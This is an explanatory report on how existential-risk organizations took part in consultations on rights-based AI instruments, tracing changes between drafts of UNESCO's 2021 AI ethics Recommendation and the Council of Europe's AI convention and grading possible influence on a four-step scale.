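# Submissions by existential-risk organizations to consultations on rights-based AI instruments

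## The organizations, the consultations and how influence can be traced

Governments and international bodies began writing general rules for artificial intelligence in the late 2010s, and several of them started from human rights. A rights-based instrument is any treaty, recommendation, law or official process that uses human rights as a main basis for governing AI. Officials usually ask outsiders for comment before they finish these texts. Companies, universities, trade unions and charities respond, as do groups whose main worry is that AI could kill very large numbers of people or end humanity.

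Those groups use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or of a similarly bad and irreversible outcome for humanity. "Catastrophic risk" means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. They often fear that AI could cause such outcomes through "loss of control", where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Seven consultations since 2019 show what happened when existential-risk organizations took part, or could have: one at UNESCO, one at the Council of Europe, three at the United Nations, one in Canada and one in the United Kingdom.

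### Five organizations

In this report, an existential-risk organization is a group that works wholly or substantially on existential or catastrophic risk, even if it does not call itself one. The term fits some of the five main organizations better than others.

The term "existential-risk organization" best suits the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 and still active. FLI's *Our mission* gives its aim as steering powerful technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks", and mentions existential risk by name. In *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), FLI called itself the civil society champion for the AI recommendations in the UN Secretary-General's digital roadmap. It has also made submissions on the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

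The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, started in 2021 to help the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, it narrowed its work to AI governance in 2023 and now describes its focus as frontier AI diplomacy, which covers research, briefings and training for diplomats on the most advanced systems.

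The Future Society does not present itself as an existential-risk group. *Mai Lynn Miller Nguyen*, a staff profile on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the organization's mission as aligning AI "through better governance". The Future Society's *International AI governance* describes its current programme as addressing "severe risks", which range from loss of human control to children's safety and rights. Much of that work concerns red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit outright.

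The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at Oxford. According to its own history, it opened in 2018 to study the unresolved questions that matter most to people trying to do the most good, with existential risk as one topic among many, and closed at the end of July 2025. Its researchers sent input on the UN advisory body's interim report in 2024.

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) describes its mission in *Who we are* as catalysing Canada's leadership in AI governance and safety. That page does not use the existential-risk label, but its *Volunteering* page focuses on smarter-than-human AI, and in 2023 AIGS Canada backed a public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its founder, Tessari L'Allié (2026), reports in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* that it had revenues of $80,000 in 2025 and has one full-time employee,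 with volunteers doing the rest of the work. The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026) lists Tessari L'Allié as a committee witness on 26 January.

### From a call for input to a final text

Procedures differ, but most follow a common order. A committee of experts, a ministry or a secretariat (the permanent staff of an international organization) writes a draft or a list of questions, then publishes a call for input with a deadline and often a form. Outsiders send submissions, and some organizations are also admitted to an intergovernmental committee's meetings as observers, but neither gives them a vote. Staff condense the submissions into a summary or a new draft. States then negotiate the text line by line, or legislators debate and amend it.

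An outsider's point can be lost at any stage, starting with the outsider's own drafting. Tessari L'Allié recalls spending weeks translating concerns about loss of control of superintelligent AI into specific recommendations for a Canadian bill. That is sensible lobbying, since legislators need specific wording to adopt, but a reader of the resulting clause may never learn of the concern behind it. A point can also be lost because of how the consultation's questions are organized. If a form has boxes for privacy, discrimination and transparency, an answer about extinction ends up under "other comments", where a busy official may have no category for it.

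Condensing contributions probably removes more of their content than any other step. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a consultation to prepare advice for the UN. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) reports that 41 people from 25 organizations took part. A survey produced 224 ideas, 93 of them proposals for principles. FLI's staff grouped similar ideas, participants voted and commented on them, and the staff then reduced the 93 proposals to five principles: mitigating risks throughout a system's life, transparency, accountability, fairness and shared prosperity. None of the five mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, even though FLI did the condensing and the participants included AIGS Canada, the Simon Institute and The Future Society. It is impossible to tell from the five principles alone whether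 anyone raised those subjects.

Official consultations can be far larger. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported in February 2026 that the federal government had used AI to parse more than 11,000 submissions on its national AI strategy. Sorting on that scale favours points that many people make in similar words, which puts a small organization with an unusual argument at a disadvantage.

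Negotiation can also weaken or remove a proposal. Where states work by consensus, one determined delegation can block a sentence, and negotiators usually respond with vaguer wording that everyone can accept. They may also move a contested point from an operative article to the preamble, where it creates no duty. In a parliament, the government's majority may vote an amendment down, or the whole bill may lapse before a final vote, along with every successful amendment.

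### Why the two vocabularies fit poorly

A human-rights claim normally has three parts: a rights-holder who has suffered or faces a wrong, a duty-bearer (usually a state) who must answer for it, and a remedy. If a public agency's algorithm wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, the family can show what it lost, the agency is answerable, and a court can order repayment. But if a company is training a system that has some unknown chance of escaping control in five years, the risk falls on everyone on Earth rather than on particular people, and the company may be in another country. If the worst happens, no court will be left to award damages, so the only useful remedy is one that comes before the harm.

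The definition of existential risk widens the gap further. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes the permanent destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". No human-rights treaty names a holder of that potential, and most of the people whose lives would make it up have not been born.

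Some of the friction is political. A rights advocate can fairly ask why a possible disaster should take committee time away from people AI systems already harm, and who chose the experts who rank the disaster first. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), written at existential-risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, made a related complaint and called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy recommendations.

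Still, the gap has narrowed. In *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), the Institute for Human Rights and Business noted that some scientists rank uncontrolled AI with climate change and nuclear war. In September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He also asked the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). However, a legal text, unlike a speech, needs a rights-holder and a remedy.

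### Three bridges

Lawyers were working on the connection between human rights and existential risk before most of these consultations opened. In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, Voeneky (2018) asked whether and how existing human-rights norms should govern dangers arising from scientific progress.

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on the right to life, states must refrain from killing and also protect people from threats created by others, including private companies. Druzin and colleagues argue that if AI could kill everyone, states that leave its development unregulated are failing in this duty to protect, even though the developers are private firms and the victims may live abroad.

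The main objection is that the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, ties the duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, and experts do not agree that this one is foreseeable. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could trigger a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war. They also accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability, only general agreement that it is above zero, which is true of a great many dangers. Another drawback for existential-risk organizations is that the right to life suits arguments about catastrophic risk much better than arguments about existential risk. It protects people one by one, so it gives no special place to the difference between a disaster that kills most of humanity and one that kills all of it.

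Climate law has made familiar the idea of a duty to future generations, under which people alive now should not use up what later people will need. But later people cannot sue to enforce it. In its 2021 climate ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state has a duty to protect the conditions of life for future generations, but held that people not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present. A state can therefore have such a duty even though no one holds a corresponding right.

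Extinction makes the problem worse. When we recognize a climate duty, we assume that people will exist in 2150 and will be worse off if we act badly. If humanity dies out, those people never exist, and it is hard to say whom the loss has wronged. GPI's philosophers published several papers on this puzzle, which depends on whether an outcome can be bad without being bad for anyone, and delegates drafting a treaty are unlikely to settle it.

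The **precautionary principle** holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against serious or irreversible damage. It comes from environmental law, and its best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Of the three ideas, it fits existential risk most closely because it was designed for uncertain, irreversible harms. Druzin and colleagues use it to address the weak point in the right-to-life argument. They argue that if precaution is a general principle of international law, uncertainty about AI does not release states from their duty to protect life.

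Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact legal scope of the precautionary principle. Extending it from pollution to human extinction is their own proposal, and states have not agreed to it. Even a state that accepted the extension would still have to decide what to do, because a licence for large training runs, an audit before release and a total ban could all count as precaution.

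A submission that makes none of these legal connections leaves officials to put its concerns into legal terms themselves. One that invokes the right to life may succeed but appear in the final text only as a general sentence about safety, which makes its source hard to trace.

### Grading a trace

A trace is content in a later text that matches a request in a submission, whether or not the submission caused the match. A four-step scale helps separate strong cases from weak ones, and an invented case shows how it works.

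In a hypothetical consultation, an international body publishes a draft recommendation with one sentence on safety: "States should assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights." An existential-risk organization proposes adding that developers of general-purpose AI (models that can perform many tasks and be built into many products) should demonstrate before release that a named officer can shut the model down within one hour, because a model nobody can stop could end humanity. The table gives four possible outcomes.

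| Step | Final text in the invented case | The rest of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that appears only after one group asked for it | "A named officer must be able to shut the model down within one hour." | No earlier draft and no other submission has the officer or the one-hour limit |
| An idea that several parties asked for | "Developers must be able to shut down a model that escapes human control." | Two governments and a consumer association also asked for a shutdown rule |
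| An idea kept without its catastrophic rationale | "Operators should be able to suspend a system that discriminates." | Shutdown survives, but discrimination has replaced extinction as the reason |
| No trace | The original sentence, unchanged | The submission is on file and nothing in the text matches it |

When two descriptions fit, the lower step applies. This happens, for example, when several parties asked for an idea and it also lost its catastrophic-risk rationale.

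Even the top step does not prove influence. The organization and the drafters may both have copied the one-hour rule from an older standard, or a delegate may have suggested it to the organization first. On the step below, the parties counted may not be independent, since ten similar submissions can come from one campaign. Four of the five organizations described above took part in the same FLI consultation in March 2023, and The Future Society helped to organize a call for red lines that more than 70 organizations signed.

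A rule can have a different effect when its original rationale is lost. A power to suspend a system that discriminates is useful once people have begun to use the system, but it doesn't address a dangerous model that is still in the laboratory, which was the case the imaginary group cared about. So a group can claim the shutdown clause in the final text as its own and still have gained very little.

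Successive drafts and compilations of comments can strengthen or weaken a case for influence. Drafts show when a change was made. If the one-hour rule is missing from the March draft but present in the June draft, a submission from April could have caused the change, but one from July could not. Drafts do not identify who made the change, and compilations only partly fill this gap. They record who asked for what and how many others asked for the same thing, but an entry is no evidence that a drafter read the comment. Compilations can also be incomplete or anonymous; FLI let its participants comment anonymously in every round.

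Negotiators' accounts are valuable because only people who were present can explain why a sentence changed. They are also awkward to use as evidence, since memories fade and everyone involved has a reason to claim a success or to deny having listened to a lobby. An account is most useful when it matches the dates in the drafts and comes from someone who gains nothing by it.

Organizations' claims about their own influence need the same handling. The Future Society wrote in a website headline that a UN General Assembly resolution on AI "reflected" its feedback, a word that would fit any of the top three steps. Tessari L'Allié writes that Canada's government adopted the top recommendation from AIGS Canada's 2023 and 2024 white papers, and that few other organizations were calling for those actions. The second point is useful evidence because it addresses the possibility that other organizations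 prompted the decision. But it still allows for some others having made the same recommendation, and their papers would have to be checked to confirm that there were few.

Organizations can also influence an instrument without making a submission. According to Digital Watch, the Simon Institute gives private support to individual policymakers, which will not appear in a compilation of submissions. Ideas about existential risk can also come from outside these organizations. When Türk, the High Commissioner, warned the Human Rights Council about existential risk, he said he shared the concerns of "industry insiders". "No trace" therefore means only that the text contains no match, and does not rule out influence. Where a body has published neither its drafts nor the comments it received, even a close match in the final text cannot go on the top step, because outsiders cannot check who else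 asked for it.

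## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, 2019 to 2021

In November 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first global agreement on AI ethics, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Supporting the Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics* (2022). The drafters based the text on human dignity and human rights, and UNESCO asked the public to comment on an early version. There is almost no record of existential-risk organizations taking part. Even so, the experts who wrote the early version called for research to avoid catastrophic harms. After the consultation, they kept the call for research but removed the mention of such harms.

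### From a study to a negotiated text

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of independent experts that advises UNESCO, laid the groundwork for the Recommendation. It reported on robots in 2017 and on AI in a preliminary study in 2019. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a briefing for those who would write the first draft, the 2019 study was the technical basis for the debate at UNESCO's General Conference that November. The conference asked for a finished text within two years.

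COMEST had found the central issues in UNESCO's fields of culture, education, science and communication. It also singled out peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges for Africa. A disaster that kills millions of people fits none of these headings well. The closest is peace, where COMEST advised that AI "should never operate out of human control".

A UNESCO recommendation is not binding and states do not ratify it, but UNESCO invites them to apply it at home and to report on what they have done, usually every four years. Governments were still careful about the wording of this one, although bold language would have committed them to little. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which came out of the negotiations that June, adds a phrase saying that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis".

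UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed 24 experts in March 2020 to draft the Recommendation. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished in about six weeks. Their text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), is dated 15 May.

The consultation ran from June to August 2020. UNESCO received more than 800 online responses, more than 500 people took part in online regional meetings, and about 500 joined deliberation workshops run by partner organizations. Together they made more than 50,000 comments on a text of 111 numbered paragraphs. These totals come from UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the revised text of 7 September. The experts had only from August until early September to revise the text, with over 2,000 comments for each of them. They can hardly have read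 every comment closely, so the revision must have depended heavily on how someone sorted and summarized them.

Governments sent written comments on the September draft, negotiated the text at intergovernmental meetings in 2021 and adopted it that November.

### An almost empty record

Web searches found no published submission by FLI or The Future Society. UNESCO's September draft gives totals for each channel but no names, so they may have answered the online questionnaire without publishing their answers. The searches did not cover the partners in the deliberation workshops run by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and Algora Lab, a research group at the Université de Montréal. The Simon Institute could not have sent a submission because it started only in 2021.

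FLI's ideas did reach the drafters by another route. UNESCO's briefing of April 2020 listed FLI's Asilomar AI Principles and OpenAI's charter in an annex of sources to consider. FLI had drawn up the Asilomar principles with AI researchers at a conference in California in 2017. Any expert who looked them up would have found the principle that people should plan for and mitigate catastrophic or existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact, and another about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

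Being on the list probably made little difference. The list also included policy documents from 27 countries and the ethics codes of about a dozen companies. For quicker reference, UNESCO's staff had prepared tables of possible principles, with extracts from the OECD, the Council of Europe, a global trade-union federation and several others, but none from Asilomar.

In May the experts named several outside initiatives in the preamble, including the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI. In September they added the Toronto Declaration, a statement on equality and machine learning by two human-rights organizations, Amnesty International and Access Now. They never added the Asilomar principles. In 2021 governments replaced all the names with a general reference to the work of companies, professional bodies and non-governmental organizations.

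At least one of the 24 experts, Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had a strong interest in the long-term risks of AI. *Professor Yi Zeng*, an undated profile, lists Zeng as founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zeng may have taken up some of those posts after the drafting, but the interest predates it. According to *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)*, an encyclopedia entry, Zeng led the team that published the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019, an initiative for the long-term research, governance and planning of AI. The principles encouraged continuous research into the potential risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

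### The sentence on catastrophic harms

In the safety section of the May version, the experts called for continuous support for "strategic research" into the risks of different ways "to realize long-term AI". The purpose was "to avoid catastrophic harms". They did not define "long-term AI" but presumably meant systems far more capable than those of 2020. This passage was the closest any of the drafters came to the concerns of existential-risk organizations.

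The sentence cannot have come from the public consultation, which had not yet opened. Zeng is an obvious candidate for its author because it resembles the passage on long-term research in the Beijing principles, and the unusual phrase "long-term AI" also appears in the name of his centre. This evidence is circumstantial, and the 23 other experts all had the Asilomar principles on their reading list. UNESCO has not published a record of who wrote what.

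By UNESCO's September draft, the experts had moved the sentence from the principles to the policy actions and shortened it. Governments were still to support "strategic research on potential safety and security risks", but the risks were now those of "AI technologies", and the references to long-term AI and catastrophic harms were gone. UNESCO gave no reason. Commenters may have objected to the phrases or found "long-term AI" obscure. The experts may also have been tidying the text, since they rewrote most of the document that summer and changed far less contentious sentences just as heavily.

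The revision was a mixed outcome for people worried about dangerous AI. In May the experts had asked for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of transparency". In September they extended the request to safety and put it directly before the sentence on research. A standard for testing safety could be more useful than a general call for research, although the draft did not indicate that the tests should cover loss of control.

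There is no submission to compare, so the Asilomar principles are the best available substitute for grading traces on the four-step scale. Compared with them, the research clause belongs on the third step, an idea kept without its catastrophic rationale. A government can now comply by funding work on hacked medical devices or biased hiring software. Both are worth funding, but neither seems to be what the May sentence was meant to cover.

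### Eight points across three texts

The table compares the two drafts of 2020 with the text that states adopted.

| Point | First version, May 2020 | Draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Research "to avoid catastrophic harms" | Research on safety risks, with no mention of catastrophe | As in September |
| Long-term effects on people | A challenge to "experience and consciousness", but "not yet the case" | A challenge to "experience and agency", with the caveat removed | As in September |
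| Human oversight | Humans decide when to cede control, and keep ultimate responsibility | As in May, with accountability added | As in September |
| Life-and-death decisions | Absent | "Final human determination should apply" | Kept, with a rule against ceding such decisions to AI |
| Irreversible decisions | Absent | Absent | Final human determination applies |
| Precaution | Absent | Named as an environmental practice | As in September |
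| Future generations | Only in the title of an older declaration | Their interests are among the objectives | As in September |
| General or superhuman AI | Only "long-term AI" | Absent | Absent |

### Human oversight

The clause on human oversight was in every version. In May the experts accepted that people would sometimes share control with AI systems because it works better, and wrote that the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains with humans. The Asilomar principles include a very similar idea, that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. But by 2020 many others were also asking for human control. UNESCO's briefing cited a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in which 69% of the AI ethics documents had principles on the subject. COMEST had also asked for human control, while noting that it could do harm in some situations. The clause therefore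 belongs on the second step, for ideas that several parties wanted.

It also protects less than it first appears to. The drafters assumed that people give up control by choice, a little at a time, and their main concern was who would be responsible afterwards. Worries about loss of control involve a different case, in which people never chose to give up control and cannot get it back. Protection in that case depends on whether the operators can physically stop the system. COMEST's 2017 report on robots had mentioned an "off switch" as one way of keeping control, and the briefing quoted the passage, but the experts left it out of both drafts.

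### Life-and-death and irreversible decisions

The rule on life-and-death decisions first appears in the September draft, so it could have come from the consultation. Its most likely source is the debate on autonomous weapons, which states had held in Geneva for several years. FLI had campaigned on these weapons since 2015, but so had a large coalition of humanitarian and human-rights groups. COMEST had also asked in 2017 whether states should ban armed drones and autonomous weapons. Medicine is another possible source, since the experts wrote elsewhere in the draft that humans should make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Because so many parties made the same demand, this clause also belongs on the second step.

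Governments were less comfortable with the subject of weapons itself. In September the experts had listed "weaponization" among the new ethical issues that AI raises. By June 2021 UNESCO's negotiated text had replaced the word with "dual use", a term for technology with both civilian and military uses. The negotiators also limited the Recommendation to ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate" and added the peaceful use of AI as an aim. The limit lets any government answer a request for language on extinction by saying that UNESCO deals with education, science and culture and that the matter belongs elsewhere.

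The word "irreversible" was added later than the other terms. It appears in neither 2020 draft, but the adopted text extends the rule of final human determination to decisions whose effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. Of all the surviving wording, this most resembles the literature on existential risk, where irreversibility is part of the definition. The resemblance is probably a coincidence. The clause requires a person to make the final decision in individual cases, such as whether a hospital should amputate or a state should deport someone. People already decide whether to train or release a dangerous model, so those decisions meet the requirement. Irreversible harm is also a standard idea in environmental law and medical ethics, and in September the experts had added UNESCO's declarations on bioethics (2005) and climate ethics (2017) to the preamble.

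The word was added after the public consultation had ended, so it most likely came from governments, either in their written comments or during negotiations. An existential-risk organization could have suggested it to a delegation, but there is no evidence that one did. Because the clause does not concern catastrophe, it can be graded no higher than the third step, and "no trace" may be more accurate.

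### Precaution and future generations

In the September draft, the experts mentioned the precautionary principle only in the section on the environment, where AI companies and users must follow standards and practices "such as precaution". This duty concerns carbon emissions and natural resources, and does not cover what a developer should do about a model that might be dangerous. The experts probably took the principle from the climate declaration, since it contains a precautionary principle and was added to the preamble in the same draft.

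A more general clause is closer to precaution, though it doesn't use the word. The experts wrote in September that where any harm to human beings is possible, there should be a risk assessment and measures "to preclude the occurrence of such harm". Taken literally, this means acting in advance to prevent an AI disaster, but also to prevent a robot vacuum cleaner from tripping someone on the stairs. A duty this broad gives regulators no reason to start with the worst outcomes, and the experts did not address how likely a harm must be before the duty applies.

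Future generations gained a larger place in the text. In May they were mentioned only in the title of UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the responsibilities of present generations towards future ones. By September the experts had made it an objective of the Recommendation to "safeguard the interests of present and future generations", and governments kept it. However, UNESCO's staff had asked for attention to "the good of present and future generations" in the April briefing, before any outsider could comment. UNESCO was repeating a commitment it had made more than twenty years earlier, so the idea belongs on the second step at best.

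The 1997 declaration would have given existential-risk organizations a better basis for a submission than anything in the AI drafts. One of its articles asks present generations to strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", so UNESCO's member states had already agreed, in general terms, that people alive now should try to prevent human extinction. A submission could have quoted that article and asked the drafters to apply it to AI. Every draft cited the declaration in its preamble, but the drafters never connected the article to AI.

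### Long-term effects and general AI

In May the experts wrote that AI could "in the long term" challenge people's special sense of "experience and consciousness", and added that this was "not yet the case". In September they replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and removed the caveat. The sentence changed little during the negotiations. It is the only passage in the adopted text about AI's possible long-term effects on humanity as a whole, and it concerns the danger that people will come to see themselves as less special. Because the idea predates the consultation and has no connection with catastrophe, it is not evidence that existential-risk organizations' submissions influenced the text.

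The Recommendation does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It declines to fix a definition of AI and describes it loosely as technology that processes information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. That description clearly covers today's general-purpose models and would also cover much stronger ones, so the Recommendation applies to such systems even though none of its rules were written with them in mind.

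The word "existential" appears in the September draft, which calls the environment and ecosystems "the existential necessity for humanity". The experts took the phrase from the April briefing, where UNESCO's staff used it to argue that AI ethics documents neglected the environment. The staff had wanted environmental protection to be one of three founding values, and it became one of the Recommendation's main themes. An unfamiliar concern could therefore become prominent in a UNESCO text if the secretariat took it up before drafting began.

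### What rights advocates gained

The experts did much more to address concerns about human rights over the same months. In May they had cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three UN conventions, on women, children and people with disabilities. In UNESCO's September draft they added the convention on racial discrimination and the two main human-rights covenants, one of which protects the right to life. They also asked for a remedy against unfair decisions by algorithms and wrote that developers may have to share code or datasets where serious harm to human rights is foreseen.

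The negotiations brought further gains. UNESCO's June 2021 text omits a passage from the experts' September 2020 draft that distinguished ethics from law and human rights. A rights lawyer would welcome the cut, since a company could have used the distinction to treat its human-rights duties as optional. In the adopted text, states also agreed that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, a red line that was in neither 2020 draft.

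These changes match what human-rights organizations were asking for at the time, but many governments wanted them too, so most belong on the second step. The Toronto Declaration is a stronger case because it has named authors, was missing in May, and was in the preamble after the consultation. The experts may still have taken it from the April briefing, though, which listed it directly above the Asilomar principles.

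Proposals for checks before an AI system reaches the public became weaker between April and September. Existential-risk organizations care a great deal about such checks because a remedy after a catastrophe is useless. The April briefing raised the possibility of ethics officers with the power to veto a company's projects. The experts kept the officers in their May and September drafts, but without the veto. In May they also suggested certifying AI systems in a similar way to medical devices, with classes based on the expected impact on human lives. By September they had dropped that comparison and described certification as a form of "soft governance".

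## The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, 2019 to 2024

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Between 2019 and 2024, two of its committees prepared the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Existential-risk organizations had better access here than at UNESCO. The Future Society was an observer to both committees, and a Cambridge research centre on existential risk answered the public consultation. There is no sign that either changed the treaty. The negotiators weakened or removed most of the early provisions that might have helped against catastrophic risk.

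### Two committees

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers, where member governments take decisions, asked a new Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. According to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022), CAHAI had 129 representatives from 47 member states, 6 observer states, 24 of the Council's own bodies, 9 international organizations, 26 internet companies, and 17 human-rights, civil society and academic groups.

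The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 and negotiated the text at ten meetings from April that year to March 2024. Russia's expulsion had by then cut the Council of Europe's membership to 46. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the other negotiators as the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Their presence made the treaty more relevant to advanced AI, since American companies build many of the leading models, but the text also had to suit governments with very different views on regulating companies. The Council of Europe counts 68 participants from civil society, academia and industry.

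### The 2021 consultation

CAHAI consulted organizations, but not individuals, from 30 March to 9 May 2021. It received 260 completed questionnaires, 234 of them from Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). Civil society sent 31% of the responses, public authorities 28%, academics 20% and businesses 19%.

Most respondents wanted binding rules. About 85% disagreed that self-regulation by companies was enough, and 55% would ban any system with a proven record of violating human rights. Asked to pick up to three areas where AI posed the highest risk, respondents most often chose justice (140) and law enforcement (132).

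Some of the questions suited existential-risk organizations. CAHAI asked what governments should do about systems that pose high risks with a low probability, which is how many people would describe the danger of an AI catastrophe. In response, 61% chose binding law, 14% a moratorium and 7% a ban. When the probability was high, support for a ban rose to 29%. Most respondents therefore wanted governments to regulate unlikely harms, but few would stop a technology because of them. These answers are weak evidence of views on catastrophe, though, because CAHAI defined a high risk only as a "high negative impact" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which could cover anything from wrongful arrests to human extinction.

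The Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021) lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, among the respondents. FLI and The Future Society were not respondents, and neither has an entry in the *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (F to M)* (2021) or the *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (N to Z)* (2021). The staff analysis of the responses gives percentages and common themes, mostly without naming who made which point, so nothing in it can be attributed to the Cambridge centre.

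One question on the consultation form listed 18 types of AI system and asked which posed the greatest risk to human rights. The list included facial recognition, deepfakes and recruitment software, but no general-purpose or highly capable AI. Respondents worried about such systems had to write them in under "other applications" or in a final box for other issues.

An answer in the "other applications" box could be recorded but still fall outside the Council of Europe's mandate. Most of those who proposed additions wanted lethal autonomous weapons on the list. The Council's analysts recorded this and added that "military uses do not fall within the competence" of the organization. Governments at UNESCO were similarly limiting their own text to that body's mandate.

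The analysts also ranked harms in a way that disadvantages catastrophic risk. They treated an unfair prison sentence based on an opaque algorithm as a direct violation of the right to a fair trial, but held that wrong medical diagnoses do not directly violate the right to health, "even though their effects may be more dramatic" in fields such as healthcare. This ranking gives less weight to the number of people harmed than to how directly someone has breached a right, whereas existential-risk organizations start from the number of people harmed.

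The CAHAI group preparing the outline of the treaty received the results as a "non-binding support tool", according to the Council of Europe's *Consultation on the elements of a legal framework on AI*.

### Observers outside the drafting group

Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists The Future Society among CAI's observers, alongside Human Rights Watch, several bar associations and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit. Observers could attend plenary meetings and submit written comments and proposed wording.

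By January 2023, the states had moved the detailed negotiation into a drafting group that admitted only potential parties to the treaty. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the negotiations for the Parliamentary Assembly, the Council's body of national parliamentarians, was also excluded. The group met before each plenary, and *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) describes how it settled some of the final compromises so late that they reached the plenary "with no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

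An observer who hears a delegation object to a sentence can immediately suggest different wording. After the change, observers had to guess from published drafts and plenary discussions which sentences delegations objected to, and they needed a state to raise any suggestion in the room for them. Their influence is also harder to trace, because only government delegates and Council staff saw the decisive exchanges. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a strong treaty, said publicly that the process had moved "away from the envisaged multistakeholder model".

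Seven observers objected at once in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), dated 28 January, pointing out that they were not part of the drafting group and citing a new judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the transparency of committee meetings. They asked states to cover companies as well as public bodies, include AI used for national security, and prohibit systems that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The signatories, which did not include The Future Society, were Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the consumer organization BEUC, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Conference of INGOs (the Council's own forum for non-governmental organizations), Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis.

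ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) reports that observers tried again that summer, writing to CAI's chair on 4 July to say they deeply regretted the exclusion and to ask for clear criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems. It is unclear whether The Future Society signed this letter. The states kept the drafting group's sessions closed until they finished the text in March 2024.

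Web searches found no published comment by The Future Society on any draft, and no sign that FLI applied to be an observer or commented from outside. Some observers were careful about what they published. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) notes that its comments were "based solely on public documents". The Future Society may have sent the CAI unpublished comments. Without them, or an account from a delegate, nothing in the treaty can be credited to it.

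### From the zero draft to the treaty

CAI's chair wrote the first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which was restricted to participants. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a public version, followed in January 2023. After a first reading by states, the chair prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. The Council of Europe (2023) published the outcome of a second reading on 18 December. CAI finished its work in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May.

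| Matter | Zero draft, June 2022 | July 2023 | December 2023 | Treaty, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | A list of banned practices, and a power to ban systems with unacceptable risks | Mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on "certain uses" | As in July, but not yet agreed | A duty to "assess the need" for a moratorium or ban |
| Risk assessment | A common method in an appendix, still blank | Severity and probability, with duration and reversibility | As in July, but partly not yet agreed | Severity and probability |
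| Companies | Full coverage | Same rules as for public bodies | Three competing options | Each state chooses how to address their risks |
| Research and development | Within scope | Outside scope unless testing or use could interfere with rights | Competing options | Outside scope, with a similar exception for testing |
| National security | A reason to limit some procedural rights | A reason for exceptions to the principles | Four competing options | States need not apply the treaty |
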